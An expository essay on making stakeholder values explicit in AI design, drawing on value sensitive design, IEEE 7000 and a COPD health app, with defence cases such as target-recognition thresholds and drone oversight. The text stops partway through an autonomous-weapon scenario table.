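# Making stakeholder values explicit and weighing them in the design of AI systems, with cases from defence

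## What stakeholder values are and how they become design requirements

Stakeholders are the people who build, buy, use or are affected by a technology, and their values are the things they consider important, such as safety, accountability or human control. Several design methods aim to make these values explicit early, turn them into requirements that engineers can implement and test, and resolve conflicts between them. The methods began in civilian computing, but researchers and defence organisations also apply them to military AI, where lives are at stake and many of the people at risk have no say in the design.

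A target-recognition system shows the difficulty on a small scale. The software gives each object a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it reports a threat. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed threats but more false alarms. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon system whose sensors detect hostile armoured vehicles with 85% precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and 75% recall (the share of real targets that it finds). Out of 100 such vehicles, it would find 75, miss 25 and raise about 13 false alarms.

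Soldiers in the path of those vehicles have reason to worry about the 25 misses. A military lawyer has to consider the 13 false alarms, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians. Families who live beside the road would presumably want an even higher threshold, or no such weapon near them. These concerns can overlap, since soldiers also fear fire from their own side, and a town that the weapon defends may care more about the misses. The system can use only one setting at a time, so somebody has to choose it.

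Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that an object is hostile, a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*. Staying silent has an expected harm of *pM*, and raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Raising the alarm is therefore less harmful when *p* is above a threshold of *F* / (*F* + *M*). The team should set the threshold at 0.5 if it thinks the two errors are equally bad, and at 0.9 if it thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Engineering alone cannot determine *F* and *M*, but any threshold implies a ratio between them, even if nobody on the team ever discussed one.

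*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats operating thresholds as one of the places where values enter a system. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in a primer on designing autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action), adds the number and type of sensors, the weights in the software and battery life. The right threshold depends on what people do with the output. The experts who advised the developers of *MULTI-CASE* (2024), a tool for criminal investigators, wanted fewer misses from software that a person steers and fewer false alarms from software that runs by itself. Presumably an investigator can throw out a bad lead, while an automatic system may act on it. If the same holds for weapons, designers can't set the threshold until they know how much control a human will keep.

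### Values, stakeholders and conflicts

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) points to a gap in this loose definition. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that does not make discrimination worth designing for. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, propose that a property counts as a value if it gives people some reason to respond favourably to an object that has it. By this test, safety is a value in a car, but being red probably isn't. The test leaves plenty to argue about, but it separates values from mere preferences, a distinction that can easily be lost in surveys of the public.

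Anyone who builds, buys or uses a system, or who bears its consequences, is a stakeholder in it. Friedman and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. Designers tend to overlook indirect stakeholders. Pedestrians, for example, are indirect stakeholders in electric cars, and it took legislation to make these cars emit an artificial engine sound for pedestrians' safety.

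Stakeholders can also be divided into the involved, who take part in decisions about a system, and the affected, who bear the results. This division is separate from the one between direct and indirect stakeholders. A weapon's operator uses it directly and suffers from its faults, yet may have had no part in its design. A procurement official may take part in every decision and never handle the weapon. A civilian near a target is indirect, affected and uninvolved. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to give reasons for including a group and also for leaving one out, and in defence the reasons for leaving a group out are often more revealing.

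The same design feature can improve or reduce safety, depending on whose safety the designer considers. Boshuijzen-van Burken compares two safety mechanisms on firearms. On a rifle such as the M16, the user moves a lever from "safe" to "fire". On some pistols, the safety is inside the trigger, so the gun fires as soon as someone pulls the trigger fully. The pistol design protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots, but it also removes the short delay that the lever imposes, which is a small loss of safety for the person at whom the gun is pointed.

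A value conflict arises when no available design fully serves two values at once. In van de Poel's example, a lighter car body saves energy but makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. Accepting less of one value to get more of another is a trade-off. According to van de Poel, stakeholders may also disagree with each other about whether a value is relevant at all, how much it matters, what it means, or what it requires of a particular design. Identifying which of these is in dispute is useful, because two people who both say "safety" but mean different people's safety will not resolve their disagreement by arguing about how important safety is.

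### Four separate tasks

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process in which people and machines have to express abstract values, put them into practice in varied settings and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. A project can do one of these tasks well and fail at another.

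Designers first have to conceptualise the value, which means working out what it is. Van de Poel uses the example of privacy in a health app, which can reasonably be understood in three ways, each leading to a different app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to decide who sees what, and to change their minds. If it means that information should stay in its proper setting, so that a doctor may see what an employer may not, the designers have to establish the norms for each setting beforehand and regulate the flow of data accordingly.

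Then someone has to express the value in a form that allows comparison, such as a score, a ranking, a minimum level, or a rule that a design either meets or breaks. Much of the debate on military AI stalls at this step. Many people endorse "meaningful human control", but according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the phrase lacks measurable criteria for what makes control meaningful when events move fast or many machines act together. If two developers both claim that their designs provide it, no one can show which design provides more.

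Reporting means recording whose values these were, what people meant by them and why the designers chose as they did. IEEE 7000 is an engineering standard for this. Unless the process requires such a record, good principles may never reach the people building the system. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the US Department of Defense's rules for buying software to an imagined AI targeting programme. Guidance on responsible AI was extensive, but the purchasing rules required no planning-phase document devoted to human oversight of AI, and no review at which a programme had to show that it had planned for that oversight.

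The fourth task is balancing, which means deciding how much of one value to give up for another. It gets most of the attention, but it goes badly if the earlier tasks haven't been done, because nobody can weigh accountability against speed without knowing what each would require the system to do.

### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for doing this is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the mid-1990s. They hold that technology is not neutral, because people shape their tools and the tools shape people's lives in turn. The choices built into an object therefore have moral weight, whereas the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" implies that only its use does. Leaving the moral choices in a design until after the product is on sale can be expensive. In 2007 a Dutch judge forbade the voting computers then in use because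 they did not guarantee a secret ballot and gave no independent way to check the count.

The method consists of three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what those values mean. For the target-recognition system, they would ask whether "safety" covers the patrol, the people in the next village, or both. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or workshops to learn how stakeholders understand these values and which they put first. Soldiers might care less about the rate of false alarms than about knowing why the system raised one. In the technical investigation, designers study how an existing product helps or hinders a value, or how a new one could support it. Here engineers would measure how the two error rates move as they change the detection threshold, and whether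 a second sensor improves both.

Designers do not have to take these steps in order. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes them as overlapping and repeating. For example, a prototype may reveal a tension that no interviewee had mentioned, and the team then has to return to its concepts. Friedman and colleagues' motto for the whole enterprise is "progress, not perfection".

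Researchers have long disagreed about where the values should come from. Friedman and colleagues once proposed a list of thirteen for information systems, including privacy, trust and accountability, and critics replied that designers should ask stakeholders and start from their answers. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, see problems with both approaches. A list can omit values that matter in a particular case, while asking stakeholders can miss important values if they don't express them or if designers don't find the right people to ask. For AI, they recommend using both sources, because its typical problems are well enough known that it would be careless to wait for someone to raise them.

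Umbrello and van de Poel also think that machine learning poses a problem for the method itself. Their example is an imaginary tax office that trains a network to pick out suspicious returns. The designers can exclude ethnicity from the data, and postcode too, because it may stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting its parts. Because a value that the designers built in at the start can be lost later, they conclude that monitoring and redesign have to continue for as long as the system is in use.

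A more basic weakness is that few people have completed the method. Boshuijzen-van Burken found that most of the literature comes from academics who report conceptual or empirical work and stop before the technical investigation. She found little work that carried all three investigations through to a finished design, and none for autonomous systems. Practitioners may do this work without publishing it. Still, as of 2023 the case for value sensitive design in autonomous weapons rested mostly on the method seeming sensible, with very little published evidence of results.

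### From accountability to a testable requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a diagram for translating abstract values, such as accountability, into design requirements. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule for respecting a value in a given context. A design requirement is a property of the system that engineers can build and check.

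*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) provides material for an example, a military surveillance drone that flies by itself and has no contact with its operator until it lands. The top-level value is accountability. Following the public-administration scholar Bovens, the paper defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

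Nobody can intervene during the flight, so people can answer for it afterwards only if human oversight covers the whole process around it, from preparation to review. This norm leads to two requirements in this setting. An authorised person must approve the flight before take-off, and after landing the operating unit must compare the route the drone flew with the planned route. Both requirements are testable, because a yes-or-no check can confirm that the approval took place and software can flag any departure from the planned route.

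Verdiesen and colleagues link the levels of a hierarchy by saying that meeting the concrete norm "counts as" meeting the abstract one in a certain context. Somebody has to decide that it does. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that the steps down a hierarchy are not deductions, and that people may reject a norm as insufficient or irrelevant.

The drone example could easily have led to different requirements. Verdiesen and colleagues treated the drone as a black box and checked only what an outsider can observe, because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people checking may not have the training to read it. Another team might hold that no one can justify a flight without knowing why the drone turned left. Its norm would be insight into the drone's decisions, and its requirements might be a log of the sensor data behind each change of course and a record of every software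 update. An investigating court would probably prefer that version, but an armed force that cannot get the source code could not use it.

Even the first version leaves room for dispute. A commander who signs forty approvals in an hour passes the test, but it is doubtful that this is oversight. Comparing routes after landing may be enough for a drone that takes pictures, but for one that carries missiles, it would report the deviation only after the strike. Choosing who draws up the norms is also a judgement. Verdiesen and colleagues give the task to all stakeholders involved in the deployment, ideally with legal advice and the operators' participation, but they do not list the people the drone observes.

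The hierarchy lets a critic say which step fails and propose another, though it does not remove such disagreements. One can also read the diagram upwards by asking what a requirement is for. According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, it may be a means to the value, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes the value possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. If nobody can give any such answer, the requirement is probably left over from an earlier project.

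### Ways of handling a conflict

Designers and those who commission them have six main ways of dealing with values that collide.

- Redesign looks for a new option in which the conflict disappears or shrinks.
- Minimum thresholds set a floor for each value, and any design that clears every floor is acceptable.
- Weights are numbers that state how much each criterion counts, so that the option with the highest weighted total wins, provided that the values fit on a common scale at all.
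- Choice under a budget gives people a list of options with prices and too little money for all of them, so that they have to show what they would give up.
- Deliberation has stakeholders exchange reasons, in the hope that they agree on a set of requirements even where they still disagree about the values behind it.
- Decision by an authority leaves the matter to a commander, a minister or a court, who then answers for it.

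Redesign is the most attractive option when it works. The Dutch government first planned to close off the Oosterschelde, an arm of the sea, with a solid dam against floods. According to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected that the saltwater ecosystem would vanish. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land and kept the water salt. A better sensor could similarly reduce both misses and false alarms in the target-recognition system, but it would not eliminate them, and its operator would still have to set the threshold for identifying a target.

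Sometimes a team can resolve a conflict between values by rethinking a requirement instead of changing the system. Van de Poel's slides give the example of privacy and explainability in medical software. If privacy means collecting no personal data, the software can hardly explain its advice about a patient. If it means collecting data only with consent, much of the conflict goes away. The danger is that a team under pressure can "respecify" a value until it no longer constrains the design.

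Thresholds, by contrast, are firm, but someone has to decide where to set them, and it may turn out that no design meets them all or that several do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes a grim example from US military practice, the non-combatant casualty value, and uses it to establish how much civilian harm counts as acceptable. This gives planners a definite number to work with, but the people whose deaths it counts had no say in setting it.

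Van de Poel warns that when stakeholders negotiate a compromise, it may reflect the views of the powerful and leave out marginal groups or future generations. Value sensitive design has a technique, called value dams and flows, that gives a minority some protection, but only if someone has consulted them. Designers using it should avoid features that some stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and normally include features that most of them welcome (flows).

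### What is different about defence

Secrecy makes value sensitive design difficult in defence, because the method calls for repeated conversations among many kinds of people and the details of a weapon under development are usually classified. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests that designers discuss hypothetical cases, or talk to each group separately so that no classified information passes between them. But people who discuss an imaginary weapon may never consider the threshold that matters in the real one, and groups that never meet cannot change each other's minds. The public debate is also so polarised that soldiers and campaigners may refuse to meet, for fear of what others will call them.

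Hypothetical cases can also make it hard to compare people's values. Boshuijzen-van Burken criticises a survey of Dutch military personnel and civilians that described an insurgent driving a car with weapons aboard, approaching fast from behind a mountain range. The scene may remind someone who has served abroad of real danger, but it is remote to most Dutch civilians. The two groups were in effect answering different questions, so their answers could differ even if they held the same values.

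Defence procurement is slow and seldom returns to earlier stages. By the time a new question about values emerges from a prototype, the person who did the conceptual work may have moved to another post, and there may be no budget for a second round.

The chain of command complicates any requirement about human control. Boshuijzen-van Burken draws on Ekelhof's account of how F-16 pilots attack a target. The pilot usually has not gathered or analysed the intelligence, and trusts superiors to have checked that the target is lawful, the onboard computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and the guidance system to steer it. Many people have made decisions before the pilot makes the last one. A design that puts all its safeguards on the operator's screen would therefore miss most of the points at which an attack can go wrong.

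Some design requirements come from law that no stakeholder can bargain away. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply to any "attack", which the First Additional Protocol of 1977 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Umbrello and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an ethical autonomous weapon is one that follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken accepts this as a minimum but doubts that it is enough, because turning a legal rule into software requires decisions about sensors, offsets and thresholds that the rule does not contain. She seems right, since the principle of distinction does not determine whether a threshold should be 0.5 or 0.9.

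The hardest condition is that many of the affected people live on the other side. Enemy soldiers, and the civilians among whom they fight, have as much at stake as anyone, but no ministry will invite them to a design workshop. The Martens clause, which has been part of international law since 1899, covers cases where no specific rule applies: civilians remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Some scholars argue that fully autonomous weapons violate the clause, citing opposition from religious leaders, scientists and civil society groups. Boshuijzen-van Burken sees the public debate as a source of values that designers could use. But a design team can most easily consult the conscience of its own public. Umbrello has even suggested drawing mainly on military stakeholders, in the hope of raising social acceptance. Boshuijzen-van Burken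 objects that values taken from the armed forces are unlikely to win society over.

In practice, other people represent stakeholders who are absent from the design process. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid that identifies people and objects that an attacker must not target. Former military personnel, technologists and a data scientist developed it with scientists, philosophers, military ethicists and legal researchers. These specialists used their knowledge of the law to represent the civilians whom the tool is meant to protect.

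## A standard for recording values, and a health application designed in workshops

Civilian projects rarely face an enemy or secrecy rules, so their designers can at least invite the people a system will affect to take part. Two healthcare projects show how far designers involved these people in practice. Researchers in Vienna tried out the methods behind a new engineering standard on a telemedicine start-up, and a Dutch research institute held workshops about an app for people with a chronic lung disease.

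IEEE 7000 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards. The IEEE approved it in June 2021, five years after authorising the project (IEEE, 2021). Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* reports that three ballots drew more than a thousand comments, and that it was difficult to put moral philosophy into words engineers could use. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the same text as an international standard, numbered 24748-7000. The standard is voluntary, and organisations of any size may apply it to any product, including AI.

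Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler of the Vienna University of Economics and Business have explained how to use the standard, in an approach they call "value-based engineering". Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and Winkler was a member, so they know it well but are not neutral about its merits. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the start-up's case and predates the standard's final text. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the approved version.

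### The process in order

A team first writes a concept of operations, a rough description of what the system will do, who will use it, where the data will go and which outside services it needs. In the start-up's case, patients would talk by video to one of the company's general practitioners. These doctors could write a prescription or a sick note, but they would mainly refer patients to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. Outside firms would supply the video link and store the health records. Spiekermann and Winkler consider such suppliers part of the ethical problem because patients whose records leak will blame the company, not its cloud provider. Off-the-shelf cloud services give customers little say over how they run, so the start-up had to look for an unusually open one.

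The team also lists the stakeholders at this stage. The start-up listed 20, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, uninsured people who do not speak the national language, and young doctors not well known enough to earn a good rating.

Next, the team elicits values. A value lead, a specialist who knows enough ethics and enough engineering to mediate between the two, puts three questions to stakeholder representatives. Each comes from a moral theory:

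- What good and harm would follow if many people used the system? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values at stake are so important that everyone should have to protect them? (duty ethics)

If the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the team should add a fourth question based on it.

The start-up's business plan had named 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions turned up 467 possible effects on values, 253 good and 214 bad. The question about consequences produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones. Doctors who rate each other might become greedy and dishonest, and patients might lie to the camera to get a sick note. But shy patients could ask about delicate matters from a distance.

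It is less clear who came up with these ideas. In their later article, Spiekermann and Winkler mention a Viennese telemedicine start-up for which innovation management students found 54 distinct harms and 63 benefits. This is probably the same company, and if so, students came up with at least some of the ideas on behalf of patients and doctors.

Value leads are supposed to keep ready-made lists of values out of this first round, although the standard has an annex of typical ones. Spiekermann and Winkler support the rule with a student exercise on a system that tracks elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which had not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and came back with "helpfulness", because people were happy to share their location if an assistant came quickly.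 But meeting the customers may have mattered more than skipping the list.

The value lead then sorts the answers into clusters. Each has a core value, which people want for its own sake, and several value qualities, which are the specific ways the core value is supported or harmed. The start-up's stakeholders mentioned control over their data, security and staying anonymous to the doctor, and the value lead grouped all three under privacy. The sorting took several days and reduced the 467 effects to 14 core values, which the team chose by how often they came up. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that counting can miss an essential value that few people mention, so they tell value leads to trust their own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders.

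Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters. The team then draws on law and philosophy to complete each cluster, because stakeholders seldom think of everything. For example, few patients will mention the right to take their data to another provider, which European data protection law grants them.

For each pairing of a core value with a value quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements. These resemble the norms and design requirements of a values hierarchy and can apply to the organisation as well as the technology. For equality, the start-up needed specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, which was an organisational requirement. One technical measure was to hide patients' insurance status from the company's doctors so that it could not bias them.

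The last step is risk-based design. For each requirement, engineers ask what could stop the system from meeting it (a threat) and design a countermeasure (a control). Where a failure could break the law or damage someone's life or health, Spiekermann and Winkler want the team to also assess how much harm it would do and choose stronger controls where the harm is greater. This would apply to nearly every weapon. They admit that the probability of a social threat, unlike that of a technical fault, is often impossible to calculate, so they ask only for a judgement on whether the threat is realistic.

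### One entry in the value register

Throughout the process, the team keeps a value register. It records the clusters and their order of priority, who took part, and where they agreed or disagreed about particular qualities and requirements. A numbering system links each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls, so that an auditor can trace a line in the product plan back to the value it serves.

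An entry on consent in the telemedicine service might look like this. The value, quality and requirement follow examples by Spiekermann and Winkler, while the threshold, threat and control are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Patients can consent easily, using information that they can reach at once and that laypeople understand |
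| Threshold | Nine out of ten test users can say afterwards who will see their data |
| Threat | Patients accept a long legal text without reading it |
| Control | A half-page summary comes first, and "decline" is as easy to find as "accept" |
| People | Who took part, who disagreed and about what, and who signed off |

The threshold matters most to anyone who wants to check the result. Many companies meet their duty to inform customers by publishing pages of legal prose, and without a threshold they could record that in a register as a success. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that the organisation agree on minimum thresholds with its stakeholders before design starts, because otherwise it may do as little as possible later.

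### Who decides what comes first

The start-up's chief executive ranked equality first, meaning that every patient should have access to good specialists, whatever their income or insurance. Spiekermann and Winkler had advised him to put knowledge first and build a platform where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses. They expected this to secure the goodwill of doctors, on which the referrals depended, and to improve care in rural areas. It would also have meant storing and sharing much more patient data, so privacy would have needed to be among the top five values. The chief executive's ranking, with trustworthiness second and accuracy third, led to a lean help desk that keeps little data and passes patients on quickly.

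Two rankings of the same 14 values thus pointed to quite different companies. This strengthens the objection to the standard that a company can document everything perfectly and still rank its values arbitrarily.

The standard constrains how an organisation ranks values through seven criteria, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote. Stakeholders must agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation must not use people merely as a means, must preserve the environment as far as possible and must consider existing ethical guidelines. It must also respect its own published principles and be able to commit to the priorities in its business mission, and its leaders must be able to take responsibility for those priorities by their personal maxims. Laws and human rights agreements also affect the ranking. If shoppers rank helpfulness above privacy, data protection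 law may still move privacy higher. Spiekermann and Winkler add that a company should be willing to abandon a product on ethical grounds.

These seven criteria would exclude a company whose business is selling its patients' data. They would not have helped the chief executive choose between equality and knowledge, since either order could satisfy all of them. The first criterion requires stakeholders to agree about the system, which is easier than agreeing about the order of its values. Several others refer to the organisation's mission, principles and leaders. Participants also rank the clusters by their importance to the organisation, and a patient might rank them differently if asked what matters to patients.

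Spiekermann and Winkler reply by drawing on Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who held that values have a natural order, in which the higher ones last longer and satisfy more deeply. Respect ranks above efficiency, for instance, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. This ranking would help in arguing against a company that put efficiency first. It is less help in choosing between equality and knowledge, because people want both for their own sake, and even Spiekermann and Winkler argued for knowledge partly on practical grounds.

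The objection is right that the procedure did not determine the ranking in this case, but "arbitrary" is too strong. The chief executive gave a reason for the ranking, and the method requires executives to endorse their priorities openly, so people know whom to blame. Consent is the weaker point. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that stakeholder representatives broadly support the ranking and that executives do not impose it by "brute force". Yet in their account of the start-up, they discussed the clusters with the chief executive and mention no patients or doctors taking part.

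*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a June 2026 paper by Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, argues more broadly that existing approaches lack ways to reason systematically about trade-offs or to make decisions about priorities explicit. The paper does not discuss IEEE 7000, whose signed register largely meets the second criticism. The first still applies to the standard, because an order of priority shows that equality comes before accuracy, but not how much accuracy the company should give up for it. Suppose a specialist with middling ratings is the only one in the region who will see uninsured patients. The ranking favours including this doctor, but if the company always followed it, the database would soon fill up with poor specialists.

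In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) suggest looking for such conflicts before anyone ranks the values. Developers of a self-driving car would model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it, then use software to find situations where those goals conflict. They would show these situations to stakeholders and correct the model. For example, a car might pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten them, and a simulation of the scene could prompt cyclists to mention splashing water or noise. The proposal is for traffic, but it would give the people ranking values something more definite to argue about than the words "comfort" and "efficiency".

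There is only modest evidence of what the standard's methods have changed. The changes that Spiekermann and Winkler describe at the start-up were to its plans: a mission, a leaner approach to data and a set of requirements, many of them organisational. In their later article, they say that a telemedicine company showed little readiness to change its mission because its business purpose was already fixed. They also quote an interview in which the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, gave Spiekermann a personal estimate that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* covers another application, a business system with an AI assistant for an Austrian training provider. The consultants who ran the workshops say that the sessions won the works council's trust and exposed risks early, but they name no feature that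 was designed differently as a result.

### Workshops on a lung-disease app

The Dutch project centred on how much one consideration should count against another. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues describe the work in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 conference paper from the research organisation TNO. They worked with Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which causes flare-ups that can put patients in hospital. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and from sensors for blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. It then gives advice, ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a health professional at once.

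Setting the point at which the advice changes involves the same kind of trade-off as setting the target-recognition threshold. Sending patients to the doctor too readily fills waiting rooms, and sending them too late harms them.

The researchers began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. They used the participants' stories to write three short scenarios about who is responsible for what when an app gives medical advice. Three colleagues from the institute then took part in a two-hour pilot workshop to identify values. For each scenario, they wrote down how they thought the app should behave and why, and then discussed their notes.

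One workshop participant said that a patient should not go to the doctor "for every cough". Participants also discussed whether the app should recommend more visits for a smoker with severe symptoms than for a non-smoker who looks after their health and would like to see a doctor for company. One participant thought that smokers had a right to keep their habit private. Another answered that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not the cause.

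Participants, like most people, found it hard to name values, so the facilitator restated their examples as values and checked the wording with them where possible. The researchers sorted the rest afterwards. They arrived at ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition.

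They used the medical literature to divide three of these (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower each one. For example, pain and stress affect well-being. Contributors to autonomy included knowledge of the illness, the possibility of making decisions, and therapy adherence (how closely patients follow their treatment).

The second workshop had three participants: a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD. They chose the three contributors that mattered most and placed cards for them along an arrow on a gameboard. The gaps between the cards showed how much more one contributor counted than another. The participants then put a coloured chip on every point of each contributor's five-point scale to show the advice they would accept there: green for care at home without medication, yellow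 for medication at home and red for contacting a professional. Finally, they considered whether a combination of factors would change the advice.

Autonomy became something a programmer could use once it was linked to therapy adherence, with a five-point scale for adherence that determined which advice was acceptable. A rule from an earlier pilot session combined adherence with another contributor, pain. Moderate pain normally calls for medication, but if the patient does not take medication as prescribed, the app should recommend a doctor, who can explain why adherence matters and find out what is preventing it.

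The rule makes medical sense, but its link with autonomy is doubtful. A patient who understands a treatment and refuses it is also exercising autonomy, yet gets the worst score on this scale. Ziegfeld and colleagues mention "executive" autonomy in passing, presumably meaning the ability to carry out a plan one has accepted, and adherence is a reasonable sign of that. Respecting a refusal would need a different contributor and perhaps a different chip. If more patients had taken part in the workshops, one of them might have pointed this out.

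The group put shortness of breath among its top three, although it was not on any of the researchers' cards. Participants added it because pain is rarely the main complaint in COPD, and they used the scale for urgency to measure it. The paper is inconsistent about the other two. It first names lifestyle and therapy adherence, then explains that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with adherence.

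The group agreed that when factors were combined, the app should follow the most cautious advice and recommend a professional if any one factor called for it. They also decided that the app should not consider staff shortages, because a shortage should not limit a patient's care. These decisions largely set aside the third value, pressure on healthcare, although the first workshop had taken it seriously. One participant noted that shortages are uncommon in COPD care and that the answer might be different for cancer. The group's rule could therefore depend on the assumption that enough staff are available, which a pandemic would overturn. Ziegfeld and colleagues advise facilitators to write such assumptions down.

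The workshops were meant to test a method and did not change the app. Ziegfeld and colleagues say they still have to work out how to turn such results into a mathematical model and how to combine the priorities of groups that disagree, such as patients and insurers. They also want to repeat the exercise with more representative participants. Although this was a civilian project with no secrets to keep, only two patients helped prepare the scenarios and one doctor with the disease helped set the thresholds.

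### A circle of values and reports for different readers

Ziegfeld and colleagues did not yet steer the second group towards the value conflicts that had emerged in the first. An earlier paper, *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022), starts from such conflicts. It arranges eleven values in a circle, so that adjacent values share a motive and opposite values tend to conflict. The arrangement follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of basic human values.

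Privacy, security and performance are on one side of the circle, opposite transparency and explainability. On the other axis, respect for the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination are opposite contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision), human control and human agency. The first three concern what is good for everyone, and the last three protect the individual a decision affects.

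Each value has criteria, and each criterion has observable signs, which may be numbers, working practices or documents. Human control, for example, has three criteria: people can influence the system, a person can review its decisions, and someone can choose whether to delegate a decision to it. The signs are continuous monitoring, set levels of human discretion and the ability to override the system. However, an inspector can find an override button without knowing whether the operator has time to press it.

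Yurrita and colleagues also match forms of report to four kinds of reader: developers, auditors, experts in the field where the system is used, and the people it makes decisions about. They illustrate this with an imaginary system that accepts or rejects life insurance applications.

| Reader | Why the system decided as it did | How it uses personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and auditors | Software that shows which changes to an application would have reversed the decision | A datasheet on how the data were collected and prepared |
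| Medical and insurance experts | Answers to "why?", "why not?" and "what would have to be different?" | No suitable method found |
| Applicants | The same kinds of answers, in simple terms | Icons and an interactive privacy dashboard |

The gap in the table is one of several they found. Developers and auditors had plenty of tools for checking fairness, but rejected applicants had little to help them judge it. A value register has a similar limitation, because its chain of numbered requirements is more useful to an auditor than to a patient.

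The circle is a helpful prompt, but it can mislead users about which values conflict. Privacy and performance are on the same side, yet some of the framework's privacy protections reduce accuracy. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that fairness can conflict with itself, because some definitions of it cannot hold at the same time. Privacy can also conflict with explainability, depending on the type of explanation. An explanation that compares an applicant with earlier customers may reveal those customers' medical data, while a general account of the rules need not. The framework also leaves out accountability, which Yurrita and colleagues regard as a matter for the organisation and not a property of the system, and this would be a serious omission for a military user.

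Yurrita and colleagues had not tested the framework on a real case when they published it, and they said that better communication would not by itself resolve a trade-off. Two later papers on the same problem, by Ziegfeld and colleagues and by Herrmann and colleagues, do not cite it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that AI ethics frameworks have converged on a small, standard set of values that may miss what stakeholders care about, and that stakeholders should define the values themselves and keep revising them once the system is in use. Their objection applies to the material Yurrita and colleagues used, since the framework's eleven values came mainly from published statements of principle, although users could add others that fit the order of the circle.

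## Experts deliberate on an autonomous weapon in the Netherlands

*Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2023) reports on a small workshop in which a panel of experts discussed an armed aircraft that can fly and attack by itself. The study was part of Ilse Verdiesen's doctoral research at Delft University of Technology, which the Royal Netherlands Army supported. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Verdiesen thanks the army for allowing the research to be independent.

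In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of homemade bombs while the aircraft protects them. It carries cameras, air-to-ground missiles, and software that recognises faces, people, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers. The participants judged six options.

| Option | What the aircraft recognises | What it does next |
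|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing more |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack |
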